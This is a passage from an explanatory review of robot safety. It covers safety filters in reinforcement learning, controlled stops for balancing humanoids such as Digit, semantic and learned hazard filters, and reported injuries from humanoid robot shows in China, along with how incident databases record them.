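2. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone, so the best safe policy is still available and earns its full reward.
3. The filter makes every other policy safe as well, so none of them can earn more than the best safe policy.

The best result with the safety filter is the best that any safe robot could achieve, but only if the same filter stays on after training. This equivalence does not cover how long training takes.

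Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car among fixed walls and pillars. One of their filters simulated a fallback before allowing each action. It prevented every violation during training, and the final policies scored at least as well as unfiltered ones. In a task that rewarded fast driving near a wall, the car also learned faster because it spent less time on dangerous attempts.

A perfect filter is much harder to build for a robot among people. Exact methods for finding all the safe states become impractical beyond about six continuous variables. A filter whose only fallback is braking also rejects some actions that would be safe if the robot could step aside. The proof assumes that the robot's surroundings follow fixed rules, but people may change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. If a filter is too cautious, the best policy it allows may be to stand still.

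### Taking the filter away

A policy trained with a safety filter can become dependent on it. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight that ran slightly outside its permitted area. They filtered the drone's actions, penalised each correction according to its size, and started every attempt from a state that the filter could verify as safe.

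The drone broke a limit in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% in ordinary training. Filtering with safe starts also brought the drone to 80% of its final score in about a tenth as many steps, although each step took several times as long to compute.

Training with the filter also reduced **chattering**, in which a policy repeatedly gives commands that would cross a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks them. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the filter to an ordinary policy after training, the drone's average score fell from 222 to 200 out of 250. The policy trained with the filter scored 214 and changed its motor commands less abruptly. Similar policies also scored well in five flights each on a physical drone.

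The score fell from 214 with the filter to 31 without it. A correction penalty ten times larger removed most of this dependence. The average score was then 211 both with and without the filter, although results without it varied widely. But every policy, even those with good scores, violated some of the drone's limits once the filter was off.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, aimed for a policy that could work without a filter. During training, a CBF filter corrects each action, and the reward includes

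$$\min(c,\,0) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

Here u_policy is the proposed action, u_safe is the corrected one, and c is negative when the proposed action breaks the CBF condition. σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with the difference between the two actions. If the filter changes nothing, both parts are zero.

In tests of the method, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rate in 1,000 random layouts.

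| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy trained without one. During training, the filter had prevented the collisions that would have taught the robot to avoid obstacles.

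Adding the safety reward largely solved this problem, but training with the reward alone worked almost as well. When both policies were tested without the filter, the one trained with the filter and the reward succeeded only eight more times in 1,000 tests, a difference that could be chance. With random disturbances added to the robot's motion during training, the gap widened, with success rates of 91.7% for the combination and 87.6% for the reward alone. The filter's clearer benefits were faster learning and fewer violations during training.

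Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them without a filter. The robot used a depth camera to steer around obstacles, even when it was commanded to walk into them. In another test, it climbed stairs with steps up to 30 cm high, using only measurements of its own body's position and movement. With a policy trained without the CBF method, the robot caught its feet on these steps and stumbled. The demonstrations show that the behaviour can transfer to a real robot, but the obstacles did not move and Yang and colleagues report no success rate for the physical tests.

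In simulation, even the best policy failed in about one in 14 layouts without the safety filter. Leaving the filter on cut failures to one in 100. The simulated robot could change its velocity instantly, which makes collisions easier to avoid, as Kim's work on momentum showed.

### Letting the robot make its own mistakes

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DODGER* that a filter should never control the robot during simulated training. If the filter corrects every bad action, the robot rarely reaches the situations its own mistakes would cause, so it may not learn how to act in them without the filter.

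DODGER still calculates the filter's correction at each step, but the simulated robot carries out its own action. The program uses the correction to subtract points according to how far the action was from the filter's choice, and to reduce positive rewards by up to a quarter when the action violates a constraint. It does not reduce penalties, since that would make a collision count for less.

The barrier function also accounts for how fast the robot and each obstacle approach one another. In simulation, a G1 had to cross an area with 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 metres per second. Park and colleagues considered training complete when the robot succeeded in at least 95% of test runs.

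| Method | Obstacles up to 0.6 m/s | Obstacles up to 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| DODGER | Complete after 114 million steps | Complete after 536 million steps |
| CBF-RL, counting only the most urgent obstacle | Complete after 277 million steps | Not complete, 88.5% success |
| CBF-RL, adding up all obstacles | Not complete, 72.3% success | Not complete, 0.4% success |

The large difference between the two versions of CBF-RL shows how much depends on how the penalties are combined. Park and colleagues themselves adapted CBF-RL to moving obstacles, so a version tuned by its inventors might do better. In a simpler test that supports their explanation more directly, they calculated which states were unsafe for a simulated car and compared them with the states that each trained program rated as dangerous. DODGER identified 94.7% of the unsafe states and CBF-RL 71.2%, and DODGER also raised fewer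 false alarms.

Park and colleagues ran the policy without a filter on a real G1 among five walking pedestrians. The robot reached its goal and touched nobody, but the barrier value briefly fell below zero three times, meaning that the robot had left the set of states the barrier function defines as safe. This was partly because the laser-based detector merged two people into one and later misclassified a nearly stationary person as approaching. Another pedestrian walked at an estimated 0.9 metres per second, slightly faster than any obstacle in training but much slower than the walking speed in the safety standards.

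### Where to use the safeguard

DODGER's approach makes sense in simulation, where a collision wastes computing time but injures no one. A physical robot trained the same way would carry out unsafe actions near people, so it is reasonable to lose some experience in order to prevent injuries. A designer could therefore let the robot take unsafe actions in simulation, then keep a shield on during any further training in a real building. None of these studies tested that sequence around people.

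The evidence for keeping the filter on after training is stronger. Some policies did nearly as well without it, but none had a safety guarantee, and in the direct comparisons the filter still prevented failures. A policy that rarely needs correction also makes the robot move more smoothly and offers some protection if the filter fails, though only against the dangers the filter covered in training.

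## What if stopping is dangerous, or the hazard is not a collision?

The braking fallbacks described earlier are safe only if an arm at rest is harmless. That is a reasonable assumption for an arm on a fixed base, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, and a robot that stops while holding a bowl of hot soup can still spill it. Other hazards, such as a cup of water above a laptop or a metal cup in a microwave, don't depend on the distance between the robot and a person.

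### Cutting the power or stopping under control

Engineers classify emergency stops by when the motors lose power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains.

Cutting the power immediately doesn't require working software. On many fixed arms, springs clamp the brakes as soon as the current stops. But a two-legged robot falls when its power is cut. If the centre of mass of a 60 kg humanoid drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 470 joules, more than 60 times its kinetic energy when walking at half a metre per second.

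A category 1 stop avoids the fall only if the robot ends in a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling. If the robot needs two seconds to lower itself, someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. The robot's joints, battery and balancing software must also keep working until it is down. If the balancing software has failed, the robot may fall whichever stop it attempts.

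The soup also limits how hard the robot may brake. Under steady braking, the surface of a liquid settles at an angle θ given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g}$$

where a is the braking rate and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second squared, the angle is about 11 degrees, and soup in a bowl 20 cm across rises 2 cm at the front rim. At 5 metres per second squared, it rises 5 cm, and sloshing can send it higher. The soup spills forward, towards whoever made the robot stop. Braking gently keeps it in the bowl but, as in the earlier example with the tea, roughly doubles the separation the robot needs.

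After stopping, the robot should put the bowl of soup on a stable surface and let go before anyone cuts the power, because without power the arm may sag and the gripper may open. Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe non-completion" for this kind of outcome, where the soup doesn't reach the table but nobody gets burned.

### How Digit learned to sit down

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves bins and parts in factories and warehouses. Digit is an industrial robot, not a service robot, but Agility has described how its safety system changed after stopping turned out to be a hazard.

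According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell over when communication between the controller and the robot failed. Stopping when the signal is lost is normally good practice, because a machine that can't receive a stop command shouldn't keep moving, but it created a new risk for a robot that has to balance.

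Agility then gave Digit an onboard safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer that can step in if the main software fails or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt if it loses communication. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling. The controller's safety functions are rated at performance level d, but a controlled stop also requires the legs to keep balancing.

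Agility didn't consider these changes enough to protect people nearby, so its deployed robots worked behind barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. When someone comes near, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027 with a pendant that lets a person stop it immediately (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

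These are the maker's claims, and a promotional video is not a safety test. A stronger case would include how long the robot takes to sit with a full load of about 23 kg and how often it fails to detect someone. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, about 2% of the three million hours needed to demonstrate performance level d by testing alone. Earlier models also worked behind barriers, so their hours are weak evidence of how a robot behaves near people.

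Agility calls what Digit 5 can do "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance. This doesn't include touching them, which a robot must do to help someone out of a chair. Agility acknowledges that public places and homes will require far more advanced technology and more evidence. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

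### A standard for robots that balance

The planned standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. As of June 2026, the standard was a committee draft under review by committee members. Such drafts normally go through further votes before publication, and their requirements can still change.

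MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, invited comments on the original proposal for the standard until April 2025. DIN, the German standards body, lists a matching European project that began in January 2026. Automation World reports that Agility proposed the standard, and the company also contributes to the group writing it. Agility is therefore helping to set the rules for its own product, although manufacturers often help write standards because they have much of the practical experience.

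The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots in other places, it refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. It also excludes loads that are themselves dangerous, such as molten metal or acid. A humanoid that serves soup in a care home would therefore fall outside this standard, even though it could fall over in the same way. A second part, still to come, will cover fitting such robots into a particular workplace.

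### The lamp, the cloth and the full container

An engineer can anticipate a fall or a spill and design for it, but a home also contains combinations of objects that nobody has thought of. In their October 2026 position paper, Tsai and colleagues argue for **open-world safety**, meaning that a household robot should meet its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, including when it can't finish its task. They describe three ways a robot can fail to meet them.

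The robot may misread the context. In the earlier example of the lamp whose cord has caught on a pitcher, a robot might not notice the cord, or might notice it but not predict what pulling it will do. A better camera would fix only the first fault. If the robot can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another angle or ask the user before it moves anything.

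Ordinary cameras miss some of the relevant context, such as temperature. A hot glass can look the same as a cold one, so a robot that can pick up either may hand a person the hot one. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for household robot policies in simulation, models temperature but gives the policies only colour images, depth and the robot's measurements of its own body. A policy would have to infer heat from signs such as steam.

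It may also forget what happened earlier. Suppose a robot wipes up wet paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the robot's task record may even list the rinse as complete. Tsai and colleagues propose that a restriction such as "do not reuse this cloth" stay in force until the robot has evidence that the same cloth is clean or an authorised person lifts the restriction.

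Finally, the robot may detect a danger too late to respond safely. Suppose it delivers an empty container and later one full of water, and someone steps in front of it on both trips. Its usual stop is fine on the first trip but throws water at the person on the second. A gentler stop would avoid both hitting and splashing the person, but only if the robot had started braking earlier.

All three household cases are thought experiments. Tsai and colleagues connect them to other groups' physical tests but report no experiments of their own. They propose a useful kind of experiment that keeps the scene the same and changes only the fact that matters, such as whether the cord has caught on the pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp the same way in both versions isn't taking the cord into account.

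Tsai and colleagues distinguish safety from capability, in reply to the objection that more capable robots will solve these problems anyway. A robot that reaches its limits can fail at a task and still act safely. For example, a robot that can't deliver a hot drink may still be able to put it down away from people. This works because the robot has detected that it is holding a drink. It works less well for the lamp, where safety depends on the same perception as the task, so a robot that doesn't detect the cord won't act more cautiously around it.

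### Turning a sentence into a forbidden region

A **semantic safety filter** enforces rules that depend on what objects are, as well as where they are. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built one for a robot arm. To apply a rule such as "do not carry water over electronics", it works as follows:

1. Software combines 50 to 200 colour and depth images into a three-dimensional map of the scene and labels each object, for example "laptop" or "book".
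2. A language model receives the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one object in the scene. It answers whether a particular arrangement, such as "above", would be unsafe. The program asks several times and takes the majority answer.
3. If "above" is unsafe for the laptop, the program extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around it. The result is an invisible column that the cup must not enter.
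4. A control barrier function (CBF) filter checks each command and changes it if it would take the cup into the column.

Brunke and colleagues describe the forbidden region with a function that is below 1 inside it and above 1 outside. For a column over a laptop, a simplified version is

$$h = \left(\frac{x}{20}\right)^4 + \left(\frac{y}{15}\right)^4 - 1$$

where x and y are the cup's horizontal distances from the middle of the laptop in centimetres. Height doesn't appear because the column extends above the arm's reach. When the cup is 25 cm to the side, h is about 1.4. At 20 cm it is zero, and closer in it is negative. From there the filter works like the CBF filters described earlier.

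The language model also determines whether the arm should be cautious near each object. In one demonstration, the filter let h shrink at a rate of at most h² normally and a quarter of that in cautious mode. In the example, a cup 25 cm to the side could approach at about 5 cm per second normally and 1.3 cm per second in cautious mode.

If the arm is holding a cup of water, the filter also discourages tilting by adding a penalty to its calculation. The arm can still tilt the cup if the other limits leave few alternatives. Brunke and colleagues used a penalty instead of a strict limit to reduce the risk that no action would satisfy all the rules.

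They tested the filter on a real arm that a person steered by remote control, with 40 runs for each type of filter. The table shows how much of the time the arm broke at least one limit in five of the eight combinations of scene and object.

| Scene and object in the gripper | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
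| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge, which can safely pass over books, but it did little to make carrying the water safe. The zeros in the last column show that the arm obeyed the language model's rules, but not that those rules were right.

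Brunke and colleagues tested the rules separately, on a list of more than 50 constraints. When asked about one pair of objects at a time, the language model found 99% of the listed constraints, but only 60% of those it proposed were on the list. The filter would therefore often be stricter than necessary. When asked for all the constraints at once, the model found only 78%. The researchers had adjusted the wording of the questions until the results on their test data were good enough, so the model may miss more constraints in a new home.

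In a real kitchen, the same filter corrected learned policies, stopping the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. The filter doesn't have to slow work down. In a user study, people steering the arm to move bottles completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it. But only the robot moved anything in these scenes, and the filter relied on a map made beforehand. A phone that someone puts on the table after the map is made has no column above it.

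### Learning when something will topple

Some hazards are hard to describe as a forbidden region. For example, no simple boundary around a stack of plates marks where a push will topple it. Tsai and colleagues point to latent safety filters, which learn to predict such outcomes.

Such a filter compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers, z, called a latent state. A **world model**, f, learns from recorded experience how an action a changes z. Another network, ℓ, learns to score each state, with a negative score if something has already toppled. Training then combines the two:

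$$V(z) = \min\left(\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\right)$$

V is negative if something has toppled or will topple whatever the robot does next. For example, a stack of plates that hasn't fallen yet still has a positive score ℓ, but if it is leaning too far for any action to save it, V is already negative. This is like subtracting the braking distance in the wall example, except that the program learns from data when it is too late to prevent the fall. The filter allows an action while V stays safely above zero, and otherwise chooses the action with the highest V.

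Nobody has to write equations for plates, cords or cloth, but the program does need examples of things falling over, which are easier to collect with wooden blocks than with hot soup. Its predictions also depend on the accuracy of the world model. If a full glass looks like the empty ones in the training data, the program could score it as safe, with no sign that the score is wrong.

### Thirty runs on a four-legged robot

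*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, which applies semantic rules to a robot that moves around a building. CORE is designed to work without a map or a list of rules prepared in advance. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, produces rules in a fixed format from the camera image. For example, a rule can mark the area around a wet-floor sign or between two traffic cones as unsafe.

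Other software then finds the sign or the cones in the image and projects the unsafe area onto a floor grid of 20 cm squares. The robot may enter a square if at least half of the observations of that square marked it as safe. A CBF filter keeps the robot inside the permitted area.

The physical test used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In three tasks, the ordinary controller directed the robot somewhere it shouldn't go. In three others, the route was safe and the filter was not supposed to interfere. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each task five times.

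CORE succeeded in 26 of the 30 runs, failing in two of the 15 safe runs and two of the 15 unsafe ones. A filter that only avoided obstacles allowed all the safe runs but prevented none of the unsafe ones. In one of CORE's four failures, the vision-language model produced an overly strict rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified objects or put boundaries in the wrong place.

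The CBF filter's task was easier because its model of the robot assumes that Spot can change its velocity instantly and can always stand still. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that faster robots would need more detailed models. In this test, though, better control would not have prevented any of the failures.

The vision-language model is also slow. On a separate set of 100 images, the chosen model identified unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time and took 4.1 seconds per answer. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but was correct only 67% of the time. In two of the 60 simulated runs, the model detected the hazard too late to prevent unsafe behaviour. Unlike a wet-floor sign, a person can move during the delay. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than six metres in 4.1 seconds, so CORE also needs a faster safeguard for moving people.

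Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that 90% of trips would be safe, if their estimate of the model's detection rate is correct. A delivery robot that makes 50 trips a day could enter an unsafe area on five of them and still meet that guarantee.

### What safety training left unsolved

Another approach is to train the policy on examples of safe behaviour and hope that it learns the rules from them. A **vision-language-action model** (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the VLA π0.5, a successor to the π0 model mentioned earlier, with a version of π0.5 that other researchers had tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations.

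Wang and colleagues tested a runtime filter, which they call a shield, on two suites from LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark. The suites cover tabletop spatial avoidance and free-space hand-object avoidance, and each has three difficulty levels, with 150 runs per level. The table shows the share of runs with at least one safety violation, with and without the shield.

| Suite and level | Original model | Original with shield | Safety-tuned model | Safety-tuned with shield |
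|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, level 0 | 84.7% | 18.7% | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Tabletop, level 1 | 34.7% | 17.3% | 23.3% | 6.0% |
| Tabletop, level 2 | 84.0% | 16.0% | 61.3% | 4.7% |
| Free space, level 0 | 72.0% | 27.3% | 76.0% | 4.7% |
| Free space, level 1 | 66.0% | 18.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Free space, level 2 | 85.3% | 38.7% | 80.7% | 3.3% |
| **All 900 runs** | **71.1%** | **22.7%** | **52.6%** | **6.1%** |

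The safety-tuned model's 52.6% is an average over both suites and all three levels, with individual results ranging from 4.7% to 80.7%. In the free-space suite, safety tuning nearly eliminated violations at level 1 but made little difference at the other two levels. An average over different tasks can therefore be a poor predictor of the model's behavior in any one of them.

The shield made a larger difference than the tuning, and the two together worked best. But the tuned model completed its task without a violation in about a quarter of runs both with the shield (25.6%) and without it (25.3%). The shield mostly turned unsafe runs into harmless failures. About 68% of runs with the shield ended with neither a violation nor a success, compared with 22% without it. Preventing violations is the right priority near people, but a robot that fails about three-quarters of the time isn't much help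 in a kitchen.

The shield checks up to five actions at a time, a quarter of a second of motion. It predicts where the gripper and anything it is carrying will go, and measures their distance from the obstacles. The arm carries out only the actions before the first one that would bring them within 6.67 cm of an obstacle. If even the first action would bring them too close, the arm backs away and upwards. Since every grasp involves contact, a vision-language model first uses the instruction to identify which objects the robot may touch. Unlike the braking shields described earlier, this one doesn't verify a fallback before each move, so it offers no comparable proof of safety.

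Wang and colleagues measured an average of 21 milliseconds for the shield's geometric check, 48 for the VLA and 171 for perception. If these steps run one after another, they take 240 milliseconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 38 cm. The shield predicts the robot's motion but not the obstacles'. Most of the 6.67 cm threshold allows for the arm's own movement, leaving about 1.5 cm for everything else, which a walking person covers in about a hundredth of a second. These settings may be adequate for avoiding a rice cooker on a table, but not for avoiding someone reaching across it.

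On a real arm, a policy that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way had to do so with an obstacle in its path. It completed the task without contact in all 20 attempts with the shield, but in none of 20 on its own. The policy had never practised with an obstacle, which makes its unshielded result look especially bad, but the test does show that a shield can add a safety rule missing from the training data.

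*CarryOn* also provides some evidence about forgotten history. In simulation, Wang and colleagues moved objects after the robot's memory had recorded where they were. The system both stored the new location and deleted the old one in 153 of 176 trials. An error rate of about one in eight is a nuisance when the object is a Rubik's cube, but it would be a serious problem if the memory recorded which cloth was contaminated or which pan was hot.

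The same system can recover from a failed grasp. In a physical test, an operator took an object from the gripper and put it somewhere else. The robot still finished the task in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 3 of 20 for the policy alone. If the robot can't recover, it tries to return its arm to an earlier position, opens the gripper and restarts the task. Opening the gripper is harmless when it is empty or holds a carrot, but a robot holding a bowl of soup would first have to find somewhere to put the bowl down.

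## What has happened where such robots meet the public?

In public, people decide for themselves whether to stand near a robot, a choice researchers controlled in most of the tests described so far. The best-documented recent injuries come from shows in China where humanoid robots dance or perform martial arts. Performing differs from service work, but some of the robots are models that laboratories also use, such as the Unitree G1.

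### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. A video shows the robot spinning into a roundhouse kick and the boy doubling over. Many children were watching from close by, and the venue had no solid barrier, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). The boy's mother said he had no serious injuries. She also complained that staff were "slow to react", according to a Shanghai Daily report cited in Zwiezen's *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (2026). The parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

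The robot was probably a G1, though this is less certain than the kick. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) says it is "believed to be" one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, says "likely" in *Incident 1536*.

Nobody has publicly established how the robot was controlled. The AI Incident Database entry lists the exact cause of the kick as unknown, and includes both motion control and remote operation among the systems that may have been involved. In *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, the parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, but the article gives no other evidence for this.

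Even if the parents are right, "operating" could mean several things that would look the same on video. Someone may have pressed a button to start a stored routine, and the robot then kicked wherever it was standing, or someone may have steered it towards the children first. In either case, a learned policy could have kept the robot balanced.

The video also can't show whether anything was monitoring the robot's distance from people. The robot kicked while a child was within reach, so any such function was missing, switched off, faulty or not designed for kicks. To find out which, an investigator would need the robot's log, including the commands it received, its sensor readings and any request to stop. A robot that performs a stored kick on command is doing what its operator told it to do, so in that case the title of one Reddit post of the video, "Robot goes rogue and kicks child", would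 be wrong.

### A girl in Xiangyang, and other injuries

More is known about an earlier kick. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth while she was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, with her kindergarten. She lost two baby teeth from the blow and two more during treatment, and needed three stitches, according to *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a report by Ziniu News (紫牛新闻).

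A museum manager told Ziniu News that the person controlling the robot, a full-time employee of the company running the exhibits, had misjudged the safe distance and operated it wrongly. The girl's mother, who watched the security video, gave a similar account. She said the robot approached under staff control, took two steps forward and spun with its leg raised while her daughter stood still.

The museum and the mother disagree about the circumstances. The museum says the robot was still in rehearsal and this was not a scheduled show. The mother says there was no barrier, no warning line and nobody assigned to watch the children. The only safeguard in either account is the operator's judgement. The newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that the family settled with the company in late August 2026, more than nine months later, and that the museum still puts on robot shows,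 in which the Unitree robot generally dances and makes simple gestures.

In March 2026, a robot hit a boy with its leg during a martial arts routine at a venue in Linyi, Shandong province. The venue had a cordon, and staff repeatedly told people to keep back, but the boy climbed over the cordon to touch the robots. The rental company said the robot can't promptly break off a routine once it has received the command, as the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reports in *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (2026).

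A child can cross a cordon like this in a second, so it protects the child only if the robot then stops. But a humanoid in mid-kick is balancing on one leg and may fall on the child if it freezes. For a routine like this, a barrier that children can't easily climb is more dependable than an emergency stop.

The barrier also has to stop the robot from reaching the audience. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path, walked into the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who had soft-tissue bruising. China Newsweek reports that this venue had no physical barrier either. A robot of that height can hit someone about 1.6 metres away by falling over, so the audience needs to be at least that far from anywhere the robot could walk.

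The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists two more cases in its AI incident monitor. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a robot that hit a child in the face with its arm while dancing in a shopping mall, then continued its routine. *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a G1 that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements.

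In a near miss in March 2026, three employees had to restrain a dancing robot waiter at a hot pot restaurant in California, according to Zwiezen. Since they had to hold it still, they probably had no stop button within reach or didn't know how to use one.

Such accidents happened before the current humanoids. In July 2016, a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping mall. The AI Incident Database has collected 27 reports about this incident.

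### Did learning play any part?

None of these accounts shows that a learned policy caused an injury. In Xiangyang, the venue blames the operator. In Linyi, the robot was following a set routine and couldn't stop quickly. A faulty learned policy might explain why the Chengdu robot left its path, but so might a slipping foot, a bad position estimate or a wrong command. The G1 that kicked the engineer may have used learned software to copy a person's movements, but if that person had kicked, the software was working as intended.

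The OECD summary of the Shaanxi case mentions an "AI malfunction" because the robot failed to detect the child. If the robot had no function for detecting people, nothing malfunctioned, and the mistake was to run it so close to children.

These cases are therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning is dangerous, and they don't show that it is safe. Most of the reported failings would matter just as much with a learned policy in control. A safety filter could have helped, because it can check commands from a remote control as easily as those from a neural network, but it would still have had to detect where the children were. Zhou Di, an engineer Yicai interviewed, warns that crowds easily block a robot's sensors and that children run about unpredictably. Zhou adds that suitable technical safeguards exist, but that at many shows the robot's torque and range of movement are not reduced,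 to keep the performance impressive.

Operators need no licence. A former robot renter told Yicai that a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two. The manager of one amusement park told China Newsweek that its robots make no large, fast movements when they interact with children, and that staff clear the area before any big move. But the manager said such precautions depend entirely on self-discipline, because the industry has no common standard. Officials in one Beijing district are trying a stricter system for commercial shows, with safety officers on site and electronic fences that keep the robot within its performance area.

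### Who keeps count?

The main public records of such injuries are the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. Both rely heavily on the press, so an injury that no journalist hears about is unlikely to appear in either. Shows have audiences with phones, which homes and hospital rooms usually lack, so the records probably overstate the danger of shows relative to other uses.

News coverage can also come late. The girl's injury in Xiangyang became widely known only in August 2026, nine months after it happened. The monitor's entry from that month, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), attributes the harm to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum had blamed the operator. The OECD says the text is AI-generated and does not represent its official views. Counts of accidents caused by autonomous robots would be unreliable if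 they were based on such entries.

The number of articles or database entries is not a reliable count of injuries. The AI Incident Database links five reports to the Urumqi kick, but several articles can repeat the same video and the same statement from the mother. The database also groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported, so one entry can cover several injuries.

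The most useful details are usually missing, such as how the robot was controlled, which software version it was running, and whether a safety function was on. In Xiangyang, the family repeatedly asked for the operating log, the operator's training records and an investigation report, but had received none of them as of 23 August 2026, according to Ziniu News. Luo Sikai, a lawyer interviewed by Yicai, says the manufacturer owes no compensation without evidence of a defect, and a log is one of the first places to look for it. After a road accident in China, the traffic police issue a report that assigns responsibility. Robot accidents often have no trusted third party to do this, so victims have to go to court.

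Nobody can calculate an injury rate from the records either, because the number of shows without an injury is unknown. Five injuries in 10,000 shows would be one in 2,000, and five in a million would be one in 200,000. Yicai cites a count of about 153,000 companies connected with robot rental in China in April 2026, but many may rarely put on a show. Insurers also lack data, because they have almost no past claims to base prices on and manufacturers may be unwilling to share their data.

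Academic research only partly fills the gap. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety and pay less attention to standards. With an injury register that had a few compulsory fields, such as the control mode, the state of the safety functions and the hours of operation, researchers could answer questions that these studies can't. Some experts have called for compulsory accident reports for robots in public places, according to China Newsweek.

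### Trials among pedestrians

Organised trials record much more than news reports do, but they often measure something other than injuries. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) asked people how they felt as a wheeled robot passed them. The robot's navigation was programmed, not learned. It used a social force model, in which the robot moves as if its destination pulls it forward and people and walls push it away. The researchers tuned the strength of these forces in simulation.

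One version also used the **projected time to collision**, the time until the robot and a person would meet if the gap between them kept closing at its current rate:

$$t_c = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2}{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v}}$$

where **d** is the line from the person to the robot and **v** is the person's velocity relative to the robot. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second towards someone 4.8 metres away. If the person walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the time is 2 seconds. If the person is walking across its path, only the robot is closing the gap, and the time is 4.8 seconds. Two people at the same distance can therefore have very different effects on the robot.

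People felt more comfortable near this version of the robot than near the basic one, although it drove more slowly. They felt even more comfortable when a person steered the robot by remote control, and their answers suggest this was because it moved more smoothly. Jafari and colleagues also tested the programmed versions among several pedestrians on real pavements.

They also prove that if there is a limit on how strongly pedestrians' reactions can disturb the system, the interaction is stable, meaning that quantities such as the robot's speed stay within bounds. This rules out a robot that reacts to people by going faster and faster, but a robot can still hit someone while its speed stays within bounds.

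Food delivery robots already share the pavement with pedestrians, and in April 2026 Zwiezen reported that some still needed people's help to cross the street.

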